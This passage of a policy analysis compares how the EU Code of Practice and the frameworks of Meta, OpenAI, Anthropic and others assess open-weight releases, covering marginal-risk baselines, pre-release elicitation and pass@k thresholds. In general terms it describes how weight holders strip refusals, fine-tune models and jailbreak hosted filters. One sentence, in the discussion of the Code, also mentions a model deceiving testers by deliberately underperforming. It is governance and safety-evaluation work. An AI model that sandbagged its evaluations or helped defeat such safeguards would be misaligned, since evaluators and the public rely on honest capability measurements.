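Publishing the weights interferes less with monitoring under Measure 3.5. Most of the Code's eleven examples of monitoring methods do not require the developer to host the model. The developer can still offer rewards for reporting faults, collect incident reports, support academic studies, and search code repositories, known malware and online forums for signs of misuse. It can log inputs and outputs only if it runs the model itself or users leave the logging in place. Tse and colleagues add that abuse of similar hosted models can give clues about what people are doing with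 downloaded ones, but they accept that such methods still leave developers knowing less about downloaded models than hosted ones.

Acting on the information is harder. A developer that learns of a danger in public weights can warn potential victims, help them strengthen their defences, and be more cautious with its next model. Tse and colleagues leave only such "ecosystem-level responses" if a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous.

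It is also unclear when the duty to monitor ends. Under the Code, post-market monitoring lasts until the model is retired from the market. If retirement means only that the developer stops supplying the model, a company that deleted its download page after discovering a danger would no longer have to monitor the copies still in circulation. If copies on other sites count as being on the market, the duty might never end.

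The duty in Commitment 6 to protect weights from theft has a clearer end, because it stops when the weights are published. Publishing therefore relieves a company of a costly obligation. Until then, the company must plan for theft by insiders and by outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack.

The duty also lapses for models weaker than a public one, so a single strong release can end it for such models at every company that has signed the Code. Because the release can't be undone, those companies have little reason to expect the duty to return. A model in staged access keeps its full protection as long as it is ahead of every public model. If its weights were stolen at that stage, the developer would no longer control whether they were published.

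## Comparing a model with what is already available

The Code's exemption from security duties rests on the idea that a thief gains little by stealing a model if a better one is free to download. Developers often reason similarly about publication, arguing that another release does little harm if people can already download something equally dangerous. This argument can be sound, but its conclusion depends on which tools the developer counts as already available.

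### Marginal and absolute risk

The absolute risk of a model is the total risk from its capabilities, regardless of what other tools people have. Its marginal risk is the risk that its release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Researchers can estimate marginal risk with an uplift study. They give one group the new model, give a control group only the existing tools, and compare how well the two groups do on a task related to a threat.

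Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices with a new model complete 50% of a set of laboratory planning tasks. The model's apparent contribution depends on what the control group may use:

| What the control group has | Tasks it completes | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks only | 5% | 45 points |
| The internet | 10% | 40 points |
| The internet and the best hosted model, with its filters on | 15% | 35 points |
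| The internet and the best open model, with its refusals removed | 45% | 5 points |
| The internet and the best hosted model, with its filters off | 60% | −10 points |

The new model performs equally well in every row, but a developer could report its contribution as anything from 45 points to a negative number.

For an open release, the control group should have what an attacker could get, which means the best downloadable model with its refusals removed, and hosted models only with their safeguards on. In the example, the best hosted model is stronger than the new one, but its filters block most of the tasks. If no comparable open model existed, publishing the new model would add a lot to what attackers could do, even though a stronger hosted model was already available. If attackers have a reliable way around the filters, the baseline is closer to 60%, but it falls again when the host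 fixes the weakness.

The baseline also varies with the attacker. A team of engineers can run a very large open model and train it further, while a novice may be unable to run it. A new model that is no more capable, but small enough to run on a laptop, would add almost nothing for the team and perhaps a lot for the novice.

### The debate of 2024

Marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists, became central to the debate about them in 2024. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had asked the US Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights, and some researchers wanted restrictions. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues objected that many studies of misuse showed what an open model could do without comparing it with what people could already do. They proposed that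 anyone claiming that open models pose a danger should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of what open models add, consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties. They applied these steps to earlier studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that most had not established the marginal risk.

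In a July 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) similarly compared open weights with closed models and other existing technology. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time, and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks in case restrictions became necessary.

Both works assessed the evidence available in 2024, when open models were much weaker. In biology, the main question was whether a model added anything to an internet search. A developer that invokes marginal risk today may instead compare its model with other open models. That test is easier to pass, and it gets easier each time someone releases a stronger open model.

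### Meta's baseline in 2025

Meta's 2025 framework covered an outcome only if it was "net new", meaning that it could not already be achieved at that scale, by those attackers or at that cost with "existing tools and resources". Meta did not exclude AI models from those resources. Read literally, if another company's open model had already made a kind of attack possible, the framework could stop covering that outcome for Meta's next release.

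Meta made another comparison in its critical threshold, which applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Under the glossary's strict definition, this meant that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies are each about to publish an equally capable model, and either model would let a small group make a biological weapon. Neither model is critical, because the group could use the other one instead, although the attack would be impossible if neither company published.

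The level below, "high", did not require uniqueness. It covered models that gave "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario, which Meta would not release. But the glossary described an uplift study as a comparison with a control group that has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. A model no better than the open models of the day could show no uplift in such a study, and Meta could then rate it "moderate" and release it, however dangerous it was in absolute terms.

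### What changed in 2026

Meta now decides whether an outcome is "net new" by comparing it with what existing tools allow "without access to general-purpose AI". Another company's open chatbot can therefore no longer remove an outcome from Meta's list, and an open release is assessed against the same threats however many similar models are public. The baseline still includes specialised AI, such as software that designs proteins, so improvements in those tools could remove an outcome from the list.

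Meta changed its main standard from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute", which it defines as being "a material factor" in an outcome. Two equally capable models can both be material factors in the same attack, so Meta cannot approve an open release merely because attackers could have used something else. The new wording is weak because it gives no numerical threshold or baseline. One reviewer might judge materiality against a world without AI, while another might compare the model with what people can already download and call it immaterial if it adds little.

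Meta still uses "uniquely enable" in part of its critical threshold, which covers cases where it cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. It still defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor", but has dropped the sentence saying that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If an equivalent model exists elsewhere, that could still keep an open release out of this part of the critical category. It should no longer keep the release out of the high category, where Meta also requires safeguards before deployment.

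The control group in the glossary can still use existing AI models. Meta therefore uses one baseline to decide which outcomes its framework covers and another to describe how it measures uplift. This inconsistency matters because Meta says its thresholds for weaponisation depend on uplift. In the invented example above, the new model adds 40 points compared with the internet but only 5 compared with the best open model. A release that looks dangerous against the baseline in the "net new" criterion could therefore look almost harmless against the glossary's. Anyone reading a Meta report on an open model will need to check what the control group was allowed to use.

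Meta's cybersecurity scenarios are ambiguous in another way. They describe attacks that cost much less or take much less time than would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". The phrase most naturally means without any advanced AI, but the glossary defines Frontier AI as a model that Meta itself is developing, which would leave other companies' models in the baseline.

The cybersecurity tests themselves depend less on this wording. The pass mark on simple hacking challenges is 75% whatever other models can do, so Meta must run harder tests on a model that reaches it, even if public models already have. One of the harder tests does depend on what is already available. Testers check whether the model can automate a step that is a "current bottleneck" for attackers, and a step stops being a bottleneck once a public tool can do it.

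### Two comparisons in the EU Code

The Code contains two rules that involve comparing one model with another. They relieve providers of different duties, and a model may qualify under one but not the other.

A model qualifies for the security exemption only if it is inferior to a model the public can download, so one that equals the public model is not exempt. The European Commission's glossary limits the word "model" to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which suggests that a very efficient open model below the legal threshold would not count in this comparison.

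The Code does not explain how to rank capabilities. A private model could be weaker than a public one on average but better at virology, which would give a thief interested in virology a good reason to steal it. Signatories have agreed to interpret every measure in light of the goal of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. On that principle, a provider should compare each dangerous capability separately before it relies on the exemption.

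The exemption covers only the duty to protect against theft and leaks. The provider must still identify and analyse the model's risks, decide whether they are acceptable, apply suitable safeguards, report to the AI Office and track serious incidents. It cannot treat the exemption as permission to publish the weights. The exemption also does not imply that the public model was safe, because a reckless release by a company outside the Code would count as much as a careful one.

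The rule in Appendix 2 uses a narrower baseline. It reduces some testing and disclosure requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The reference model is usually one that has completed the Code's full assessment, been found to pose acceptable risks, and had its report delivered to the AI Office. The provider must know enough about the reference model, which the Code presumes if the provider developed it. The provider must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

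The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question. The provider must not foresee a materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of the relevant dangerous ability, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The provider must also know of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

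A provider that meets these conditions does not need to have independent evaluators test the model for that risk, or to give them free access for monitoring afterwards. It can also skip some public summaries and, if the model qualifies for every identified risk, the six-monthly updates to its report. It must still assess the model and find its risks acceptable.

The reference model may not have been shown to be safe, because a model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a reference without having completed the assessment. A provider could therefore compare a new open model with one it published before the Code, as long as it had no reasonable grounds to doubt the older model's safety.

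A hosted model is a poor reference for an open release. Even if the two have identical benchmark scores, the open model lacks the host's filters, which is a known difference in safeguards, and attackers can retrain it, which is a new way for harm to occur. A provider that applied Appendix 2 properly would have to use an open model as its reference or run the full set of tests.

A reference model can also lose its status, for instance when new evidence shows that its risks are not acceptable. The provider then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. If it has already published the new model's weights, the tests it skipped may reveal a danger that it can no longer remove.

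### When a rival releases first

Some developers have stated what they may do if competitors release dangerous models with weaker protections. A clause that OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 allows it to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, find that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI is currently rewriting the framework, so the wording may change.

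Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, although it always kept the right to revise that policy. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take in any case from stronger recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It may justify going ahead partly through a "marginal risk analysis", which argues that its own systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

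If Anthropic relies on that argument while judging the industry-wide risk to be high, it must also use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the board's members, must also approve the report.

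Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company's marginal contribution is small. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi treats this candour as the key aim of the reports.

Comparison with competitors can also raise Anthropic's standards. Anthropic makes two commitments about models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has the lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it can match those measures. Both commitments require evidence about other companies, and Anthropic expects to lack that evidence in many cases.

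The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework includes a shorter reservation that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's 2026 framework has no separate clause on rivals, but a rival's model can still affect the result through the baselines described above.

The case for these clauses starts from a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Withholding a capability that anyone can download also hurts legitimate users. For example, a hospital's security team might want to use the model to find flaws in the hospital's software, while attackers would already have an equivalent.

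Honesty is another reason. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice. Employees and regulators can hold a company to a written procedure more easily than they can detect that it has quietly stopped following a commitment.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause soon after it appeared. Companies could use each other's weaker safeguards to justify weakening their own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this decline, but still allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. GovAI gives Anthropic's change qualified support, but is concerned that others will use it as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adequate countermeasures.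 It also points out that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. A company that wants to launch a product may not be a reliable judge of its rival's safeguards, especially if it cannot see the rival's internal tests.

Small marginal contributions to risk can also add up to a large total. If ten comparable models are on the market, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little. All ten then stay on the market, and the total risk does not fall. Anthropic's disclosure rules would make the total risk easier to see, and its duty to encourage regulation addresses the cause, but neither makes Anthropic's own model safer.

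These clauses suit hosted models much better than open weights. If OpenAI loosened a filter in response to a rival's hosted model, it could tighten the filter again once the rival fixed or withdrew that model, but it could not take back weights it had published. OpenAI would also struggle to show that its published weights had more protective safeguards than a rival's hosted model, since anyone could train the published model to stop refusing requests.

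A rival's open release gives a firmer basis for adjustment because nobody can recall it, which makes it the clearest example of a risk that other systems unavoidably pose. Even so, OpenAI would have to show that publishing its own weights did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that its safeguards were more protective than those on the rival's weights. For Anthropic, the rival's release would affect hosted products, since its policy discusses weights only as something to protect from theft and tampering.

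### How small additions accumulate

Every release in a series can pass a test that measures only marginal risk, even if the series ends in serious danger. Suppose that the best open model scores 40 on an index of dangerous capability, and experts agree that serious danger begins at 60. A release passes if it adds no more than 5 points to the score of the best open model at the time. If five developers then publish models one after another, each scoring 4 points higher than the last, every release passes and the fifth model scores 60.

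| Release | Best open model before | New model | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 44 | 48 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 48 | 52 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 52 | 56 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 56 | 60 | 4 | 20 |

Every release passes the test, and the fifth reaches the danger line. After *n* releases the best open model is at 40 + 4*n*, so the test slows the increase but never stops it. Blaming only the fifth developer would be unfair, because it added no more than the others did.

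Small steps are also hard to measure. Suppose the scores are the percentages of people who complete a task in an uplift study. Researchers would need about 2,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 44% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need only about 95 per group to detect the whole rise from 40% to 60%. A series of ordinary-sized studies could therefore find no significant uplift at every step, while a single study using the original baseline would reveal the change.

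An absolute ceiling prevents this. If developers agreed not to publish any model that scored above 55, 5 points below the danger line, that rule would block the fourth release. Meta's pass mark for hacking challenges is somewhat like a ceiling, but reaching it triggers more tests rather than a ban. The Code also tends towards absolute limits, because signatories must normally define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do.

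A capability ceiling on open releases is harder to defend once someone has ignored it. If an open model that scores 65 is already public, a developer gains little safety by withholding one that scores 58, so an exception for that case seems reasonable. But if the exception lets each release score 4 points higher than the best public model, the capability of open models can keep rising beyond the level considered dangerous. Limiting the exception to models clearly weaker than an existing open one would avoid that, though a weaker model could still add some risk if it were much cheaper or easier to run.

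With a fixed baseline, developers compare every release with the same starting point. If they always measured from 40 and allowed 5 points in total, the second release would fail at 48. Meta's current "net new" criterion uses a largely fixed baseline, because it excludes general-purpose AI however good public models become. Arithmetically, a fixed baseline with a limit is equivalent to a ceiling, which is 45 in the example above. The practical advantage of a fixed baseline is that researchers can measure a difference between two groups without first agreeing on a scale of danger. But as more people use AI daily, the control group becomes less realistic, and researchers learn less about what withholding the model would achieve.

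OpenAI and Anthropic have used baselines tied to a particular year. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, before the launch of ChatGPT. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers a model that lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means.

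A baseline fixed to a date does not move when later models are released, but the choice of date affects the result. A control group with the best models of 2023 has more help than one with the tools of 2021, so the same new model would tend to show less uplift over the 2023 group. The company can also move the baseline to a later date when it revises its framework. In the example, a developer community that reset the baseline each January and allowed 5 points a year could publish one 4-point improvement annually, and the best open model would still reach 60 in the fifth year.

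Anthropic can compare a model with the capabilities of 2023 to decide whether it has crossed a dangerous threshold, and with competitors' current models to argue about how much risk its own deployment adds. Its reports must also cover the remaining absolute risk, so a long series of small increases should at least be visible in them. Most open-weight developers have made no comparable promise.

The Code's reference rule could allow a slower accumulation of capability. A provider may disregard a minor increase in capability over its reference model, and once the new model has completed the full assessment, it can become the reference for the next one. Ten minor increases might therefore add up to a major one. The provider must still find each model's risks acceptable and allow a wide margin for uncertainty, which limits the accumulation. But independent evaluators, who would be well placed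 to notice the trend, may not have evaluated the later models.

None of the five developers in the example is responsible for adding up the others' releases. Of the bodies in these rules, the AI Office is best placed to do it because it receives reports from every signatory. Signatories must explain in those reports whether a model materially changes the overall risk landscape. The AI Office would still need to count releases by companies that have not signed.

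### The gap between open and hosted models

The marginal risk of publishing a leading model depends on how far existing open models trail it. In October 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag at less than a year. These are estimates of general ability, and the gap in biology or cybersecurity may be wider or narrower.

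In biology, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, which may weaken the model's knowledge of that subject while hardly affecting its average score. In cybersecurity, a model's performance depends heavily on the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. People who download weights can keep improving that software, so a test on release day may overstate the lasting gap.

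The importance of a lag in months also depends on when a capability becomes dangerous. Suppose hosted models reach a dangerous level in March and open models would reach it in September. Publishing a leading model's weights in April brings the danger forward by five months. Publishing them in October, when an equivalent is already public, adds much less. The lag is roughly the time society gains from keeping the best weights private. Defenders could use that time to repair software with the help of hosted models, or to extend the screening of DNA orders.

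In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its hosted model Astra could discover and exploit new flaws in many well-defended systems largely on its own, if it had suitable tools and access. To see how close open models are to that level, testers would have to remove the refusals from the best ones, train them further, and run the same evaluations. OpenAI made a more limited comparison with other open models before it published gpt-oss in 2025.

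Meta's reports should provide some evidence of this kind, because the company promises to include test results for a "reference class" of comparable models from Meta and other developers. The comparison will be fair only if testers work equally hard to bring out the abilities of every model. If Meta tested a new model lightly but used the best published scores for rival models, it would underestimate what the release added.

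## What must be tested before weights are published

How hard testers need to work on a model depends on what outsiders can do with it. Testing the finished product, with its refusals and filters in place, shows how the model responds to an ordinary user, but someone who downloads the weights can remove these safeguards and train the model further on a subject of their choice. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents during a test may lack the knowledge, or its training may only suppress the answers. The difference matters less for a hosted model as long as its safeguards hold, but a developer needs to know which is true before publishing weights.

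### Three tests that answer different questions

Developers use the word "evaluation" for several procedures. One measures the capability of a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers whatever it is asked. Another measures capability after further training in a dangerous field, such as virology or hacking. A robustness test measures how well the safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them.

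Suppose testers ask three versions of a model the same 100 questions about a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the developer considers a score of 60% too high (the numbers are invented).

| Version | Correct answers | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| As shipped | 6% | What an ordinary user gets |
| Refusals removed | 48% | What the model already knows |
| Refusals removed, then trained in the field | 66% | What a skilled holder of the weights could make of it |

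Only the last version exceeds the limit. A developer that stopped testing after removing the refusals would conclude that the model was safe to publish. This mistake is most likely when the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data, because an attacker may be able to put some of that material back.

A robustness test instead measures how much effort an attacker needs to get from 6% to 48%, such as a few clever prompts, an afternoon of fine-tuning or several weeks of it. If even the version trained in the field stays below the limit, weak refusals matter little for the risk in question. If it exceeds the limit, the case for publishing depends on how well the safeguards survive further training (tamper resistance).

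These tests are easy to confuse because they can all involve fine-tuning. Testers use it to remove refusals, add skills and attack safeguards, so a promise to "fine-tune the model" before release is ambiguous unless the developer specifies the purpose.

Testing a model by training it to be dangerous has drawbacks. The developer must protect the resulting model from theft, and the test may overstate the risk if the developer's staff achieve more than any realistic attacker could. The test can also understate the risk, because attackers may later use methods not yet invented. METR considers tests of fine-tuned models especially relevant when users can fine-tune the model themselves or when the developer later improves its own fine-tuning. It adds that these tests help anticipate the risks of stolen weights.

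### The attacker Meta assumes

Under its 2026 framework, Meta first runs deliberately sensitive tests meant to confirm that a danger is absent. If a model scores high, Meta follows up with more realistic tests, expert attempts to misuse the model, or uplift studies. It typically tests a version without safeguards, and it withholds some tests from the teams that train the model so that they can't tune it to pass.

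Testers give the model the tools and supporting software that people could use to enhance it. They may also combine it with other models and split a harmful task among them. Meta may consider the cost of an attack and other obstacles, such as the need for computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory.

When Meta tests its safeguards, it assumes "competent, incentivized adversaries" whose abilities depend on the form of release. For closed deployments, these attackers can use the model's programming interface and the best available techniques for drawing out its capabilities, including manual or automated jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) and examples placed in the prompt. For open weights and fine-tuning interfaces, they can also train the model further.

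The rules for measuring capability also depend on the form of release. Meta says its testers "may" fine-tune any model on relevant material and remove its refusals. If Meta is considering releasing the weights, or might offer a fine-tuning interface, it "will" train the model in the specific dangerous field to try to establish an upper bound on its capabilities. This is the clearest promise on the subject in the developers' texts compared here, and it applies even before Meta has decided on the release.

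The term "upper bound" is optimistic, however, because a training run shows a level that an attacker could reach, and another team with better data might go further. The result would approach an upper bound only if the testers had at least the resources of any plausible attacker and kept training the model until it stopped helping. Meta has a similar rule for testing agents (models that use tools to work through a task), which gives them a generous allowance of text, up to the most the model can handle at once or the point where performance levels off. There is no equivalent rule for the length of the training run.

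Meta's 2025 framework was much vaguer. Tests had to account for the planned release, and testers gave the model tools and software that a particular attacker might use. The main text mentioned fine-tuning as a safeguard that Meta applies and as a feature of versions it might release, but not as something an attacker might do. The passage on jailbreaks and similar attacks covered models that Meta was not considering for external release. A tester could have followed the framework before an open release without training the model in a dangerous field.

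### Meta's cybersecurity ladder

Under Meta's cybersecurity rules, a model's rating can change with the assumed attacker. For internal use and continued development, Meta tests the base model. For its own apps and API, it adds supporting software and relevant tools to the test. For open weights and fine-tuning interfaces, it also fine-tunes the model. The cybersecurity list does not include weights sent to a few vetted partners, although the general promise of domain training should cover them.

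Testers start with simple challenges, each with a single target, minimal defences and a solution of a few steps. The model may have to break into one vulnerable machine or solve a puzzle from an earlier hacking competition. The challenges could come from Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. The model works in "unguided mode", without hints that break the task into smaller steps.

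If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" until the complex tests are finished. The first step of Meta's escalation procedure is confusing because it appears to send models that score below the threshold to the complex tests. The next two steps clarify this by applying the provisional rating to models that meet the threshold and exempting those that do not.

In one of the complex tests, which involve realistic attacks, the model must break into a network, gain greater privileges, move between machines and reach its objective while avoiding basic detection. In another, it must find and exploit a serious flaw in a software project of realistic size. For this second threat, working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software would justify a "high" rating if the attack could plausibly lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

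Because the ratings apply to a planned deployment, one model can have two ratings. For example, a model whose highest category score is 68% with tools and 81% after fine-tuning would be rated "moderate or lower" for Meta's ordinary API and provisionally "high" for an open release. Meta could launch the model on its API while running the harder tests for the open release.

Other risk areas have less detailed rules. For fraud, Meta identifies what holds criminals back, then designs tests around those limits. For chemical and biological weapons, it compares the model with domain experts where possible, but gives no capability score at which the rating changes.

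### What a score of 75% means

Meta's 75% is a pass@10 score. Pass@k is the probability that a model completes a task at least once in k independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

If a model succeeds on 13% of attempts, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.87^10, or about 25%, so its pass@10 score is about 75%. A model can therefore reach Meta's threshold while failing roughly seven out of eight attempts.

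| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 13% | 75% | Over 99.9% |

Counting the best of ten makes sense for a screening test, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. But people who hold the weights can make as many attempts as their hardware allows, without a host's rate limits. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts scores 18% on Meta's measure and looks harmless, yet someone who tries a hundred times will probably succeed. This matters most when failed attempts have no consequences, as when an attacker searches for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer. Failed attempts against a live network can alert its defenders.

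A category score also averages over different tasks. In a category of 20 challenges, one model might always solve 15 and never solve the other five, while another solves each challenge on 13% of attempts. Both score about 75%, but the first is far more reliable. Meta does not specify how many challenges a category must contain. In a category of eight, a single challenge changes the score by 12.5 percentage points.

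The threshold for confirming a "high" rating is less clear. Meta bases it on "reliable and consistent success" at realistic challenges, but its example requires the model to complete only one challenge from the network suite, within ten attempts and without setting off an alert. Suppose the suite has 20 such challenges and the model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt. With ten attempts at each challenge, or 200 in total, it has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The model would then be rated "high", though hardly anyone would call it reliable. The example's standard is more cautious, and better before an open release, because attackers who have the weights can raise a low success rate.

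### What signatories of the Code must test

For many misuse risks, the European Commission's Code in effect requires a provider to fine-tune a model in a dangerous field before publishing its weights. This follows from the Code's general requirements, as it has no specific rule about such fine-tuning.

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, with fine-tuning among the listed methods, and to match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in each risk scenario. If a provider plans to publish weights, those actors will be able to train the model, so testing it only with prompts would not match their abilities. The glossary supports this reading because, in risk assessment, "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards. A provider therefore cannot assess only the version it intends to ship.

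Testers must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately performing badly. They must test the model with tools and software that match those users are likely to connect to it. These include tools and software already used with similar models, unless the provider can rule out similar use of its own model.

The safeguards that Measure 5.1 requires need separate tests. Under Appendix 3.3, signatories must check how well these safeguards withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks. The more a signatory's case for going ahead depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. It must also consider how likely the safeguard's effectiveness is to change. Signatories should expect effectiveness to decline once the weights are public.

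Measure 7.3 requires the provider's report to the AI Office to compare the risks with its safeguards in place against the risks with the model fully elicited. A large difference suggests that the safeguards work, which may be reassuring for a hosted model, but it is a warning before an open release because people who hold the weights may be able to eliminate the difference. The provider must also explain how it elicited the model and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which would help the AI Office notice if refusals had kept the scores low.

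Under Appendix 3.4, testers need adequate computing power, staff and engineering support, along with access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, they should also be able to inspect the model's internal workings. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum testing time for most risks and methods. This helps prevent a rushed launch, but it may be short for a team that has to collect specialist data, train several variants and test each one.

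Under Appendix 3.5, independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. A provider can skip this step only if the model is exempt through comparison with a safe reference model, or if the provider searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. The Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days. A provider that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators are particularly valuable before an open release because they may think of attacks that the provider's staff have missed.

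### What other developers promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to Meta's promise. OpenAI designs its tests to approximate everything the assumed attacker could get out of the model, using the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons. It says testers should also adjust this work to the expected level of access, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released", but does not specify whether that means training in a dangerous field. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, which is more realistic than Meta's description.

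OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not commit the company to testing a fine-tuned version of a model. It also makes the use of independent evaluators optional, with the word "may". The Code's stricter rule on evaluators still applies to OpenAI, because the company has signed the Code.

OpenAI's planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework may not clarify the rules on open weights. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring, alignment and security measures OpenAI wants to combine in the new version. Monitoring and security protect a model only while OpenAI controls it, and the announcement does not mention published weights.

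METR's comparison of safety frameworks, updated in December 2025, shows how much the other promises varied at that time. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, since replaced by version 3, required tests of models without safety training because jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible. Anthropic promised at least basic fine-tuning to reduce refusals and improve how the model followed instructions and used tools. It would also consider what a realistic attacker could gain from further fine-tuning. These rules applied even though Anthropic did not plan to publish the weights, which makes sense because someone who stole the weights could fine-tune them too.

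Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework was less specific. The company said it would "seek to equip" models with suitable software and "other augmentations", but the passage METR quotes does not mention fine-tuning. Version 3.1 has since restructured the risk management section, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Microsoft's promise is stronger in one respect, because its methods include fine-tuning to improve the capability under test, and it says testers' resources should reflect those available to the attackers in its threat models. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, also lists fine-tuning. Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" but doesn't explain in the quoted passage how it will carry them out.

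METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks it compared commit to eliciting models' full capabilities during testing. NVIDIA's is the most notable omission, because the company publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. NVIDIA may still run such tests, but METR's comparison does not indicate that NVIDIA's framework required them.

| Text | Refusals removed for testing | Further training to raise dangerous capability | Does the form of release change the test? |
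|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | No explicit promise | No explicit promise | Yes, in general terms |
| Meta, 2026 | Listed as an option | Promised for open weights and fine-tuning interfaces | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes | Fine-tuning if weights will go out; purpose unspecified | Yes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No explicit promise | No explicit promise | No explicit rule |
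| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Yes | Possible gains considered | No; it assumed theft was possible |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (replaced) | Not in the passage METR quotes | Not in the passage METR quotes | Not in the passage METR quotes |
| NVIDIA, as of December 2025 | No elicitation commitment found by METR | No elicitation commitment found by METR | No elicitation commitment found by METR |
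| The Code | Included in the assessment | Required where needed to match likely attackers | Yes, through the assumed attackers |

### What developers still decide for themselves

Even the stronger promises leave a developer free to choose its tests. Meta says it has no fixed set of evaluations for every model and chooses them based on the model's capabilities and the latest research. This is reasonable because a fixed list would soon become too easy, and developers could train their models to pass it. But two open releases may go through different tests, which makes their results hard to compare.

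The frameworks also have no common pass mark. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, sets its sample cybersecurity threshold at 50% reliability on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Meta's 75% threshold applies to simple challenges with ten attempts at each, and reaching it only triggers more tests. Because the two percentages measure different things, comparing them does not establish which threshold is stricter. OpenAI also sets indicative scores in advance, but its Preparedness Framework does not list them.

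The simulated attacker's training budget may matter most. In the earlier example, suppose 1,000 training examples raise the score from 48% to 55%, and 100,000 raise it to 66%. If the limit is 60%, whether the model passes depends on which budget the developer chooses. None of the texts specifies how much data, computing power or expert help testers should use. A signatory could give its fine-tuning team €1 million, which the European Commission assumes is the upper limit on the budgets of outsiders trying to steal unreleased weights, but the Code does not require this.

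Meta promises to describe its elicitation methods, and the time and resources it spent on them, in its public preparedness reports. Outsiders could then judge whether the simulated attacker was realistic. But Meta promises only to publish each report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", so outsiders may not see the budget until the weights are already public. OpenAI had to choose its own budget when it trained a test version of gpt-oss to be dangerous before releasing the model in August 2025.

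## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing its weights

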